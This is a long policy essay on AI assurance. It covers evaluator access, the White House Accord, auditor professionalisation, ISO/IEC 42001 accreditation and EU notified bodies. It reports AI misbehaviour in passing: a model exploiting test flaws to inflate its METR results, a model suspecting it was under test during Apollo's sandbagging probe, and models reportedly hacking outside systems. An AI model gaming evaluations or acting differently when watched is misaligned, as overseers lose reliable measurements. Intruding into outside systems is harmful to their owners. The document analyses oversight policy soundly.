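Another argument for negotiation is that evaluation methods are changing too fast to write into law. Evaluators used to type a question into a model and judge the answer. Current models use tools and work through long tasks, so their results also depend on the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry.

OpenAI cites several outside evaluations in which such choices changed the result. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the test.

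Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead the developer to block its release, and the model still answered correctly. The result was only partly reassuring, because in 52 per cent of these samples the reasoning traces contained clear signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

A law passed in 2024 that prescribed question-and-answer tests or a fixed testing budget would now be producing misleading results. This is a good argument against writing test procedures into law, but a much weaker one against a legal duty to give auditors access, because the law could let auditors choose their own methods.

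### How OpenAI negotiates access

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms on which the company gives outside testers access to its models, and includes excerpts from its contracts. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and by default get models that are ready or intended for release. If an evaluation requires more, OpenAI may add private information or a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. For GPT-5, testers in cybersecurity and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations read the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI has since arranged for selected assessors to work inside the company, but the 2025 terms are the clearest account of an ordinary contract.

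OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment.

The publication terms are stricter. A tester may publish her work for non-commercial purposes if it discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the tester learned by using that version. So if she finds a serious flaw in an early version that is never released, she needs OpenAI's permission to publish it. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those that cover trade secrets.

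OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the review to those grounds. The contract also defines confidential information broadly enough to include the company's finances, its customers and the contract's own terms. It gives the same protection to information that would help a competitor as to information that would help someone build a weapon, so OpenAI decides case by case which concern matters.

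Limited access can still improve a developer's work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune it into a serious biological or cyber threat. It spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended changes. OpenAI says it changed its final procedure as a result, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. Reviewers who work from a developer's results depend on what it chooses to show them. But requiring the assessors to repeat the whole experiment might have meant no outside review, because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment to run it.

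In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state in each report the claim they are testing, such as how capable a model is or how well its safeguards resist attack. The report should also describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for distorted results. OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the strongest performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding tool. A developer's help is valuable here. GPT-5.5, for instance, does better on long hacking tasks when the harness condenses earlier work to save space, and an outsider who didn't know this would underestimate the model.

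All these disclosures are subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". The list also omits access the developer refused and passages it removed, so an evaluator could follow the guidance fully without telling readers about either.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent policy built on this approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns. The text is one page long, with another page for signatures.

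Mascellino describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and oversee the response. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

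The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
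| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

An audit needs criteria, but the auditor starts a month before the deadline for the standards, which the company under audit writes itself. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the September text, she would assess whether the controls work, but under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, she would "monitor model safety". She could assess the controls largely from documents and interviews, but monitoring safety would require continuing access to the models.

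The Accord leaves that access to the company and the auditor to negotiate. It sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of their independence. The auditor has no deadline to finish, and the December commitments do not include publishing the audit report. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

### What California and New York require

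Two state laws require frontier developers to disclose information, but neither requires an outside audit. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. These documents must cover the company's use of outside evaluators, though a company that used none would apparently comply by saying so. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false or missing disclosure, whereas the Accord has no such penalty for a broken promise.

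SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and public safety. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's published contract terms, which do not require the company to explain what it removes. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

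New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. It will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it sets up a state office to oversee them.

### The objection to voluntary terms

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, or agree a scope that left out the main risks. Customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

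Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor who would also gain from such rules, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and the bank faced this kind of price difference when choosing between a £15,000 audit and a £60,000 one.

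Recent events also support the critics. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives had the information and did not act on it. An outside auditor would be most useful in such a case, but only if she could see the warnings, and under negotiated access the same executives would have a say in whether she could.

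Defenders reply that a modest agreement now is better than a strict one that nobody signs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026), although Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a start, and Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Outside government, Londono welcomes voluntary commitments as a route to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), but accepts that they leave questions unanswered.

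This reply is partly persuasive. The companies set dated commitments just over two months after signing, a pace few legislatures could match, and they can revise their standards as testing improves. Desai herself warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. The government also has other powers, as it showed when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

But the need for flexibility explains only some of the gaps. An agreement could leave test methods open and still require auditors to have no financial stake in the controls they judge, or to disclose what the company would not let them see. The Accord also follows an earlier attempt in 2023, when the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments, some of which called for third-party oversight, from seven AI companies. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would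 audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

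## The case for building an assurance profession

The White House Accord calls for outside auditors but doesn't specify what they should know. Anyone can claim to be an AI auditor, and no professional body can take the title away for poor work. Advocates of an assurance profession would fix this first, arguing that more access is of little use to assessors who can't interpret what they see, and that even a good standard needs someone with the judgement to apply it.

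Emma Logan, deputy president of Britain's chartered institute for IT (BCS), told a conference in Edinburgh that society demanded qualifications, codes and oversight from doctors, lawyers and engineers after learning, sometimes painfully, what happens without them (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). She thinks AI assurance has reached a similar point. Boards and governments badly want assurance, but the people who provide it use the term in different ways and have no settled career routes.

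The research literature is just as vague about who should audit AI systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews documents on auditing AI systems as a whole and finds that over half do not specify the auditor's role. Some vagueness is to be expected, since about two thirds of the audits it covers were only concepts or proposals. In American aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a particular quality-management standard.

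In BCS polling reported by the Engineering Council, 82 per cent of respondents thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards, and 75 per cent said they would trust someone more if they were on a public register. The polling is evidence of demand for registration, but not evidence that registration would improve audits. BCS is also a professional body that would probably gain members and influence from registration.

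### Certificates, registers and the power to strike off

The UK government's roadmap distinguishes between professional certification and professional registration as ways of recognising competence. Certification helps someone develop expertise in a particular subject, usually through a course and an exam. In registration, a regulated industry authority checks the skills, knowledge and experience a person already has against a professional standard, like those that teachers, dentists and lawyers must meet. A register is a current list from which the authority can remove names, whereas a certificate mostly records what someone knew when they took the exam.

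A competence framework sets out what people in each role need to know and be able to do. For the bank's audit, it might require auditors to know enough statistics to see that 400 CVs were too few, and enough employment law to know that the tool's treatment of age and disability also mattered. A code of ethics covers conduct, such as declaring conflicts of interest and turning down work one isn't competent to do. It might have obliged the £15,000 firm to warn the bank, before the bank signed, that the vendor's limits could make the results useless.

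A professional code has some force if the body behind it can expel members who break it. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. Two of them wanted regulators to act against people who break professional norms or no longer deserve their credentials, and the paper concludes that any certification scheme will need a way to deal with malpractice. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that could certify auditors, review the quality of their audits and revoke credentials. They also think lead auditors should perhaps sign their findings, because research has linked this requirement to better results in financial auditing.

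Striking someone off a professional register matters only if it makes it harder for her to get work. An AI auditor removed from a voluntary register could keep selling audits to any customer who didn't check, whereas a dentist who loses her registration can't practise. BCS proposes making registration a condition of all public-sector technology roles, including contractors' roles, which would close part of this gap. The government has so far committed only to a voluntary code.

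### Why Britain started with people

The roadmap compared professionalisation with two other ways of raising quality. The government could have encouraged certification of assurance processes, which would give a quality mark to a particular method, such as a bias audit, or relied on accreditation of assurance firms.

With process certification, a buyer like the bank could ask every bidder for the same mark and know roughly what it would get. Because the marks would rest on international standards, British firms could also use them to sell abroad. BSI, Britain's national standards body, already offers a service that uses an international standard on measuring bias to test algorithms and datasets, and the government thought a certificate based on that standard might follow.

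But most of the relevant standards are new and few firms have adopted them. Assurance providers also combine several processes in different ways for different clients, so certifying one process might reveal little about the whole job. The government worried that certificates would imply agreement on best practice where none exists, and that firms would find it harder to change a method once they had certified it. It was also concerned about the time and expense. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and in a 2021 survey many firms said they had opted out because of the expense.

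The government thought it would be hard to write general requirements for accreditation because assurance firms do such different things. The standards that accredited firms could certify against were also few and narrow. The government concluded that the market was not yet mature enough for either process certification or accreditation to deliver its full benefits.

The same immaturity also hinders professionalisation, because nobody can examine auditors on best practice that does not exist. The government partly accepts this. It thought that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard straight away might be premature, and that AI assurance would be hard to separate from data science, cybersecurity and privacy. It chose to write the code of ethics and the skills framework first and leave certification or registration until later, perhaps starting with AI auditing because it is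 one of the more mature specialisms.

This order makes sense because some professional duties don't depend on unsettled methods. For example, an auditor can be honest about the limits of her evidence before the field agrees on how to measure bias. However, buyers must wait longest for the part they could use, a list of vetted auditors.

The roadmap's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which was created to address similar problems in another young field, including a lack of common professional standards and of diversity. The Council assesses practitioners against a general standard of competence and commitment, and it divides cybersecurity into specialisms. Employers can therefore look for both general competence and the particular skill a job needs. The roadmap gives no evidence on whether this has led employers to hire better people.

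Another route is to extend an existing profession, accountancy. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), published by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, quotes the institute's head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah. She says that AI assurance providers could use ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, although people disagree about whether it is sufficient. Accountants also have a code of ethics that covers independence and competence, but most would still need help from someone who understands the models.

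### What AI auditors need to know

The roadmap's research with the Alan Turing Institute looked at auditing as an example of the wider field. It also found that every audit role requires knowledge of regulation, ethics, particular sectors, and risks and how to reduce them. Auditors who examine a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

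Most of these skills already appear in Britain's occupational standards, which describe what a job requires. But the standards don't mention AI assurance or audit, or specify which combination of skills an auditor needs. Courses in cybersecurity, data science, internal audit and software engineering each cover part of the job, but someone who wants to become an AI auditor has no clear route through them.

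The roadmap does not explain how the researchers reached these findings or how many auditors they consulted. Its list of evidence includes a roundtable with assurance providers on auditing skills, so the findings may largely reflect what employers say they want. Those preferences are useful for designing a course, but they do not show which skills lead to better audits.

Groves and colleagues found broad agreement that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreement about how much of each. They conclude that a team of specialists would be more effective than one person who knows a little of everything, provided the specialists can explain their work to each other. Small firms may struggle to pay for such a team. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit state how any missing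 expertise affects its conclusions. For example, an assessor without a lawyer could report the gap in shortlisting rates and add that she had not judged whether it was lawful.

### The consortium's first year

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to lay the foundations of the profession. BCS leads the consortium and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding members as UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK runs an advisory group for industry. The consortium will initially run for one year, and BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what it should produce in that time.

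| Area of work | Promised in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills | A skills and competencies framework for assurance professionals |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Information access | Requirements on what assessors need to see |
| Data standards and work across borders | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt, and on making the UK's framework compatible with those abroad |
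| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth, adoption and future professionalisation |

The roadmap had put registration after the code and the framework, but BCS now expects to design a registration process alongside the code, because a register will probably be used to show who follows the code. The consortium still has to decide how registration and certification should relate, and whether the profession should include people who check their own employer's systems.

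Most of the work so far is unfinished. *One year on* (2026), techUK's programme for a September meeting about the roadmap, described the code, the framework and the map of information needs as under way. It also said the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body. On 30 November, Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, described the consortium as "driving work on the profession". The consortium's first-year outputs are not due until about June 2027.

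BCS is a slightly awkward choice to lead the consortium because it campaigned for registration, already issues a certificate in the ethical building of AI, and would be an obvious candidate to run a register. Groves and colleagues found that many interviewees thought their own organisation was the best one to certify professionals. The paper warns that, without a trusted body to judge quality, people with other motives could capture the industry. Having UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute in the consortium should help, but the organisation that writes the entry requirements should probably not be the only one that profits from them.

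### Where the £11 million went

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund, the government's fund for new methods, was due to take its first applications in spring 2026. In January, NPL, the national institute for measurement science, announced it would set up a Centre for AI Measurement to deliver the fund's objectives. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, put the government's investment at £10.5 million.

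The government's procurement website, Find a Tender (2026), gives the same figure before VAT, or £12.6 million with VAT, and estimates that the contract will run from April 2026 to March 2030. According to Find a Tender, the department justified not holding a competition on the grounds that, for technical reasons, NPL had no competitors and there was no reasonable alternative to it.

Even before VAT, the contract equals about 95 per cent of the announced fund. Unless the government adds money, little will be left for assurance firms that hoped to apply for grants. In September, however, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so these firms may yet receive some money.

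The Centre will research ways of evaluating AI, especially highly capable systems, and help companies develop and check new assurance products. It is at an early stage. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, says NPL asked for evidence until 9 October to help decide which testing problems to take on first. Better measurement would give a future profession a firmer basis for training and exams, but buyers would still need another way to identify auditors who can use it properly.

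### Credentials already on sale

Many credentials are now available, but few require candidates to carry out an audit. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, used its experience of teaching data protection officers to create a course and certificate in AI governance. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam and don't need work experience. Groves and colleagues cite this as an example of a scheme tailored to people who manage AI within their own organisations, so the certificate doesn't show that its holder can test another company's system.

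ISACA, an international association of IT auditors and security specialists, aims its Advanced in AI Audit credential at experienced auditors. Applicants must already hold a recognised audit qualification and take a multiple-choice exam. ISACA therefore relies on the earlier qualification as evidence of practical experience, which applicants may have gained by auditing ordinary accounts or IT systems.

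ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI, trains and certifies AI auditors under its own programme, as does BABL AI, a company that audits hiring tools. The International Association for Algorithm Auditors offers training and a code of conduct. Britain also has a register of AI practitioners, which the Institute of Science and Technology set up mainly to recognise people who design and build AI (IST, 2023).

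In most of these cases, the organisation that teaches or examines the candidate also certifies her. The government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued such certificates. Some issuers may be accredited by another country's national body, but a British buyer may not know how far to trust that accreditation. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which is which. DRCF, a forum of British regulators, planned to look at credentials for practitioners and systems during 2026.

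A multiple-choice exam can test whether a candidate knows what a margin of error is, but not whether she would notice that her own sample was too small while under pressure from a client. A practical exam could give candidates a flawed system, incomplete documents and a deadline, and ask for a signed report. This would be a better test, but slower and more expensive to mark.

*Audit Cards* (2025) suggests a simpler remedy. Each evaluation report would describe the auditors' expertise, experience, familiarity with the technology and formal credentials, along with any background that might affect their judgement. Assessors could do this now, without waiting for a professional body. But readers would have to judge the qualifications themselves, and seeing both firms' staff lists had not helped the bank do so.

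### Whether one profession can cover the field

A single profession would have to include people who test hiring tools for bias, people who check whether a model can help make a pathogen, and people who review a company's complaints procedure. SFIA, a skills framework for digital jobs, treats AI assurance and governance as a set of responsibilities spread across an organisation rather than as one role. Even within technical testing, one person interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

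A certificate broad enough to cover all this work may mean little. It could do harm if it gave someone the confidence to approve a system for a bank when she knew nothing about financial regulation. A narrow certificate would mean more, but a new kind of AI system or a change in the law could make it obsolete.

Professional certification usually combines a common core with specialist tracks. A privacy professional, for example, can start with a general certificate and add one in healthcare. Groves and colleagues recommend the same for AI assurance, with tracks in subjects such as technical testing, risk management and law. They also point to regular recertification, which British toxicologists undergo every five years. Five years would be far too long for anyone testing frontier models, given how much the methods have changed since 2024.

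Tracks make the problem manageable for ordinary commercial audits, where many methods are reasonably well established. They will probably help less at the frontier, because so few people assess frontier systems full time that the handful of developers who hire assessors mostly know who they are.

### Whom credentials might exclude

Some of the most useful testing has come from people with no auditing credentials, including an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. If developers or regulators listened only to registered professionals, they would miss such findings. Expensive training courses could also keep out people who know how AI affects a particular community.

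techUK (2025) therefore wants certification to allow many routes of entry and to count experience as well as formal study. Registration could do this more easily than a course, because the assessor looks at what an applicant can already do. It also makes sense to limit any requirement to people who sign formal audit reports. A hobbyist who finds a way round a chatbot's safeguards can demonstrate it, and nobody needs to see her certificate.

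Experienced people may also decide not to apply for a credential. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that many people already doing the work had plenty of expertise and did not need another certificate. If they stayed away, the credential could become a sign of inexperience. A profession would need to recruit some respected practitioners early, perhaps through a separate level of the credential for people who have already carried out audits.

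### Why a qualified auditor still needs access and independence

The bank's assessor was competent, but that didn't help her when the vendor refused her requests. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that auditors need independence as well as competence, and that regulation should give them access to proprietary information about the data and the model. It says firms that both audit and consult have a serious conflict of interest, and passing an exam would not remove it.

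A profession could still strengthen an auditor's position. If every registered auditor had to refuse to give an opinion without a minimum of evidence, a vendor could not avoid that requirement by switching to a more lenient registered auditor. The consortium's work on information access could define that minimum for each type of audit. The rule would work only if customers insisted on registered auditors and the vendor wanted their business more than it wanted to protect its secrets. The UK government has said only that it will explore ways to put the consortium's guidelines into practice.

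An individual auditor has limited control over her work. Her employer usually negotiates the fee, decides the size of her team and how long they have, and may hope to sell the same client other services next year. If she refuses to sign off, the firm can give the job to someone who will.

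## The case for accrediting and inspecting assurance firms

Some reformers want an outside body to accredit and inspect assurance firms, because striking one auditor off a register does not change how her employer runs its audits. Such a body can check things that no exam for individuals covers, such as whether the sales team can overrule the auditors, and can review the files from last year's audits to judge the quality of the work. If a competent inspector had examined both firms that bid for the bank's audit, the bank would at least have known whether the cheaper one usually did proper work.

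### How the accreditation chain works

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023, is the most developed example in AI. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible for what and how staff assess risks and correct mistakes. A certification body, such as BSI, audits a company against the standard and issues a certificate, and a national accreditation body, such as UKAS, vets the certification body.

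Accreditation bodies in different countries then review one another. Under a recognition arrangement long run by the International Accreditation Forum, a global association of accreditors, members accept one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A British certifier's certificate should therefore be as acceptable in Singapore as a local one. The arrangement doesn't automatically cover every standard, so a buyer offered a foreign certificate should check that the arrangement covers AI management.

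| Who does the checking | What they check | Standard they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Certification body | How a company manages its AI work | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| National accreditation body | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Accreditation bodies from other countries | The national accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any kind of management system, while ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks applicants against both using a published form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The applicant lists which of its procedures meets each clause, and the board's assessors mark each answer yes or no and add comments. Accreditors also observe certifiers' audits, as UKAS was doing in Britain, the United States,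 China and India in September 2025.

A firm can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without any accreditation. In a press release reprinted as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warns that unchecked AI auditors could create a "wild west". BSI sells accredited certificates, so it benefits if buyers insist on them, but the bank's experience suggests the worry is reasonable.

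### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of a certifier

The rules on independence are strict. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. The general standard bars certification bodies from selling management-system consultancy to anyone. The people who carry out an audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

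Auditors need roughly a university-level education, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least a year's experience related to AI. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of supervised audits. Each audit team must understand the kinds of AI its client uses, though no individual auditor has to know every kind.

Lead auditors would normally have learned the job on audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Because the standard is too new for many people to have done so, experience of information-security audits will be accepted instead until the end of 2027. Until then, some lead auditors may have much more experience of security than of AI.

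ISO/IEC 42006 also gives certifiers a rule about access that the bank's assessor lacked. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client intends to withhold confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit adequately without this material, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until they agree on access.

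Each accredited certifier decides for itself what counts as adequate, although in theory they should all reach the same answer about the same client. A certifier that badly wants the fee may therefore apply a lenient standard and approve a client that another has turned away.

### What the certificate leaves unknown about a model

If the vendor of the bank's CV tool had held an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certifier would have audited the vendor in two stages. It would first have studied the vendor's documents to understand how the vendor planned to manage AI, then checked that the vendor followed its own policies and that its management system worked. The certifier might have confirmed that the vendor had a policy on bias testing, ran its tests on time and acted on the results. But it could have done all this without testing the tool on any CVs itself.

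The bank would have learned something useful about the vendor, since a company that records its tests properly is more likely to notice a problem. But it would not have learned whether the tool favoured one set of names, because even a well-run company can sell a model with a flaw that its tests miss.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The NABCB form adds that this kind of audit does not check legal compliance and that auditors examine only a sample of the evidence. A certified vendor could therefore be selling a tool that breaks discrimination law.

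The certificate may not cover the part of the company that built the tool. The client proposes the scope, though the certifier must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Each certificate names a particular version of the "statement of applicability", which defines the scope. A buyer should ask the vendor for that document, because the certifier will normally confirm the client's name and the scope but keep most other information confidential.

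### Accreditation in Britain so far

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is now past the pilot stage described in the government's roadmap. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completing the UKAS process and another 12 were working on their applications. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to succeed; it already had accreditation in the Netherlands. Two more of the seven, ISOQAR and LRQA, have since been accredited. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's success in March.

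In August 2026, UKAS also accredited PECB, which says it was the first organisation UKAS accredited to certify individuals who implement and audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). A year earlier, the government had found no UKAS-accredited issuer of certificates in AI assurance, so the accreditation begins to fill that gap. However, PECB's certificates also concern management systems, and an auditor who holds one may never have tested a model.

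The UK government suggested that assurance firms could seek certificates for how they manage their own work, and thought this might be the most feasible way to raise their quality in the near term. Buyers can already use CertCheck, a UKAS search service, to find accredited certification bodies. But accreditation to certify management systems does not show that a firm can run a sound statistical test of a hiring tool, which is what the bank needed.

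### What the EU demands of a notified body

European Union law requires some assurance firms to be vetted. Under the AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems must show that their systems meet rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For some systems, a notified body must carry out the assessment. A member state authority designates each notified body after checking that it meets the Act's requirements.

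The European Commission's *Article 31* page lists the requirements for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its senior managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, and it may not do consultancy that conflicts with its independence. It must have permanent access to technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI. If it subcontracts work, it needs enough in-house expertise to judge the results. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the national authorities that oversee them, and it normally needs liability insurance.

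Designation covers particular types of AI. A list that the EU added to the Act in 2026 has separate codes for systems that process text, systems that process images and video, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A firm designated for face recognition therefore can't use that designation to assess a chatbot. This makes designation a more precise signal of a firm's competence than a general certificate in AI auditing.

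The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out what notified bodies may see. Where relevant, they get full access to the data the developer used to train and test the system. They can ask for more evidence and run their own tests if they are not satisfied with the developer's. They can examine the model's parameters, but only if they give reasons and have exhausted every other reasonable way of checking. Advocates of deep access would want white-box testing much earlier in a rigorous audit.

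Several rules make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient notified body. A developer must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45*. The Commission must investigate, where necessary, if there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*.

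Approval also doesn't last if the system changes too much. The developer has to report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues warned about companies that add tools or loosen filters after an assessment, and this rule should catch some of those cases.

### Which high-risk systems may be self-assessed

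Notified bodies do not assess most categories of high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk because of how people use them. The EU's 2026 amendments revised the rules for AI in products.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI for employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice or critical infrastructure | The developer |
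| Biometric AI, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometric AI, if those standards are missing or only partly applied and no official substitute has been followed | A notified body |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever the rules for that product require |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a developer who follows them is presumed to have met the law. The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* lists employment among the self-assessed uses, so if a vendor sold the bank's CV tool in Paris, the law would class it as high-risk and still let the vendor assess it. The vendor would check its own quality management system, documents and development process, under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment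 Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore become a reason to let developers keep assessing themselves.

### Late standards and late notified bodies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in writing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

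For biometric AI, the delays reinforce each other. A developer that follows complete harmonised standards can assess its own system, but if neither those standards nor substitute common specifications from the Commission are available, it must go to a notified body. Late standards would therefore send more work to notified bodies while member states were still designating them.

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 35* page explains that the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these bodies and what each may assess. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies, which could delay AI-enabled medical devices.

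The Omnibus is meant to ease the shortage by using firms that already assess products such as medical devices. These firms may assess the AI in those products if earlier checks covered their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A firm can make a single application under the AI Act and the product law where the product law allows it.

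Many existing systems will not have to be assessed even after the new dates. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the vendor launched its CV tool in Europe in November 2027 and didn't change the design, it might not have to assess the tool even against its own standards.

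### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the AI Act. In July 2025, the EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show how they meet the law. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers that sign it agree to test these models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too.

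To qualify under the Code, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk it will examine, and skill and experience in testing models. It must have suitable information security and agree to protect any confidential business information it receives. Unlike a notified body, it doesn't need an official designation, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own evaluator qualifies.

A developer may go without an outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also go without one if it searched early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

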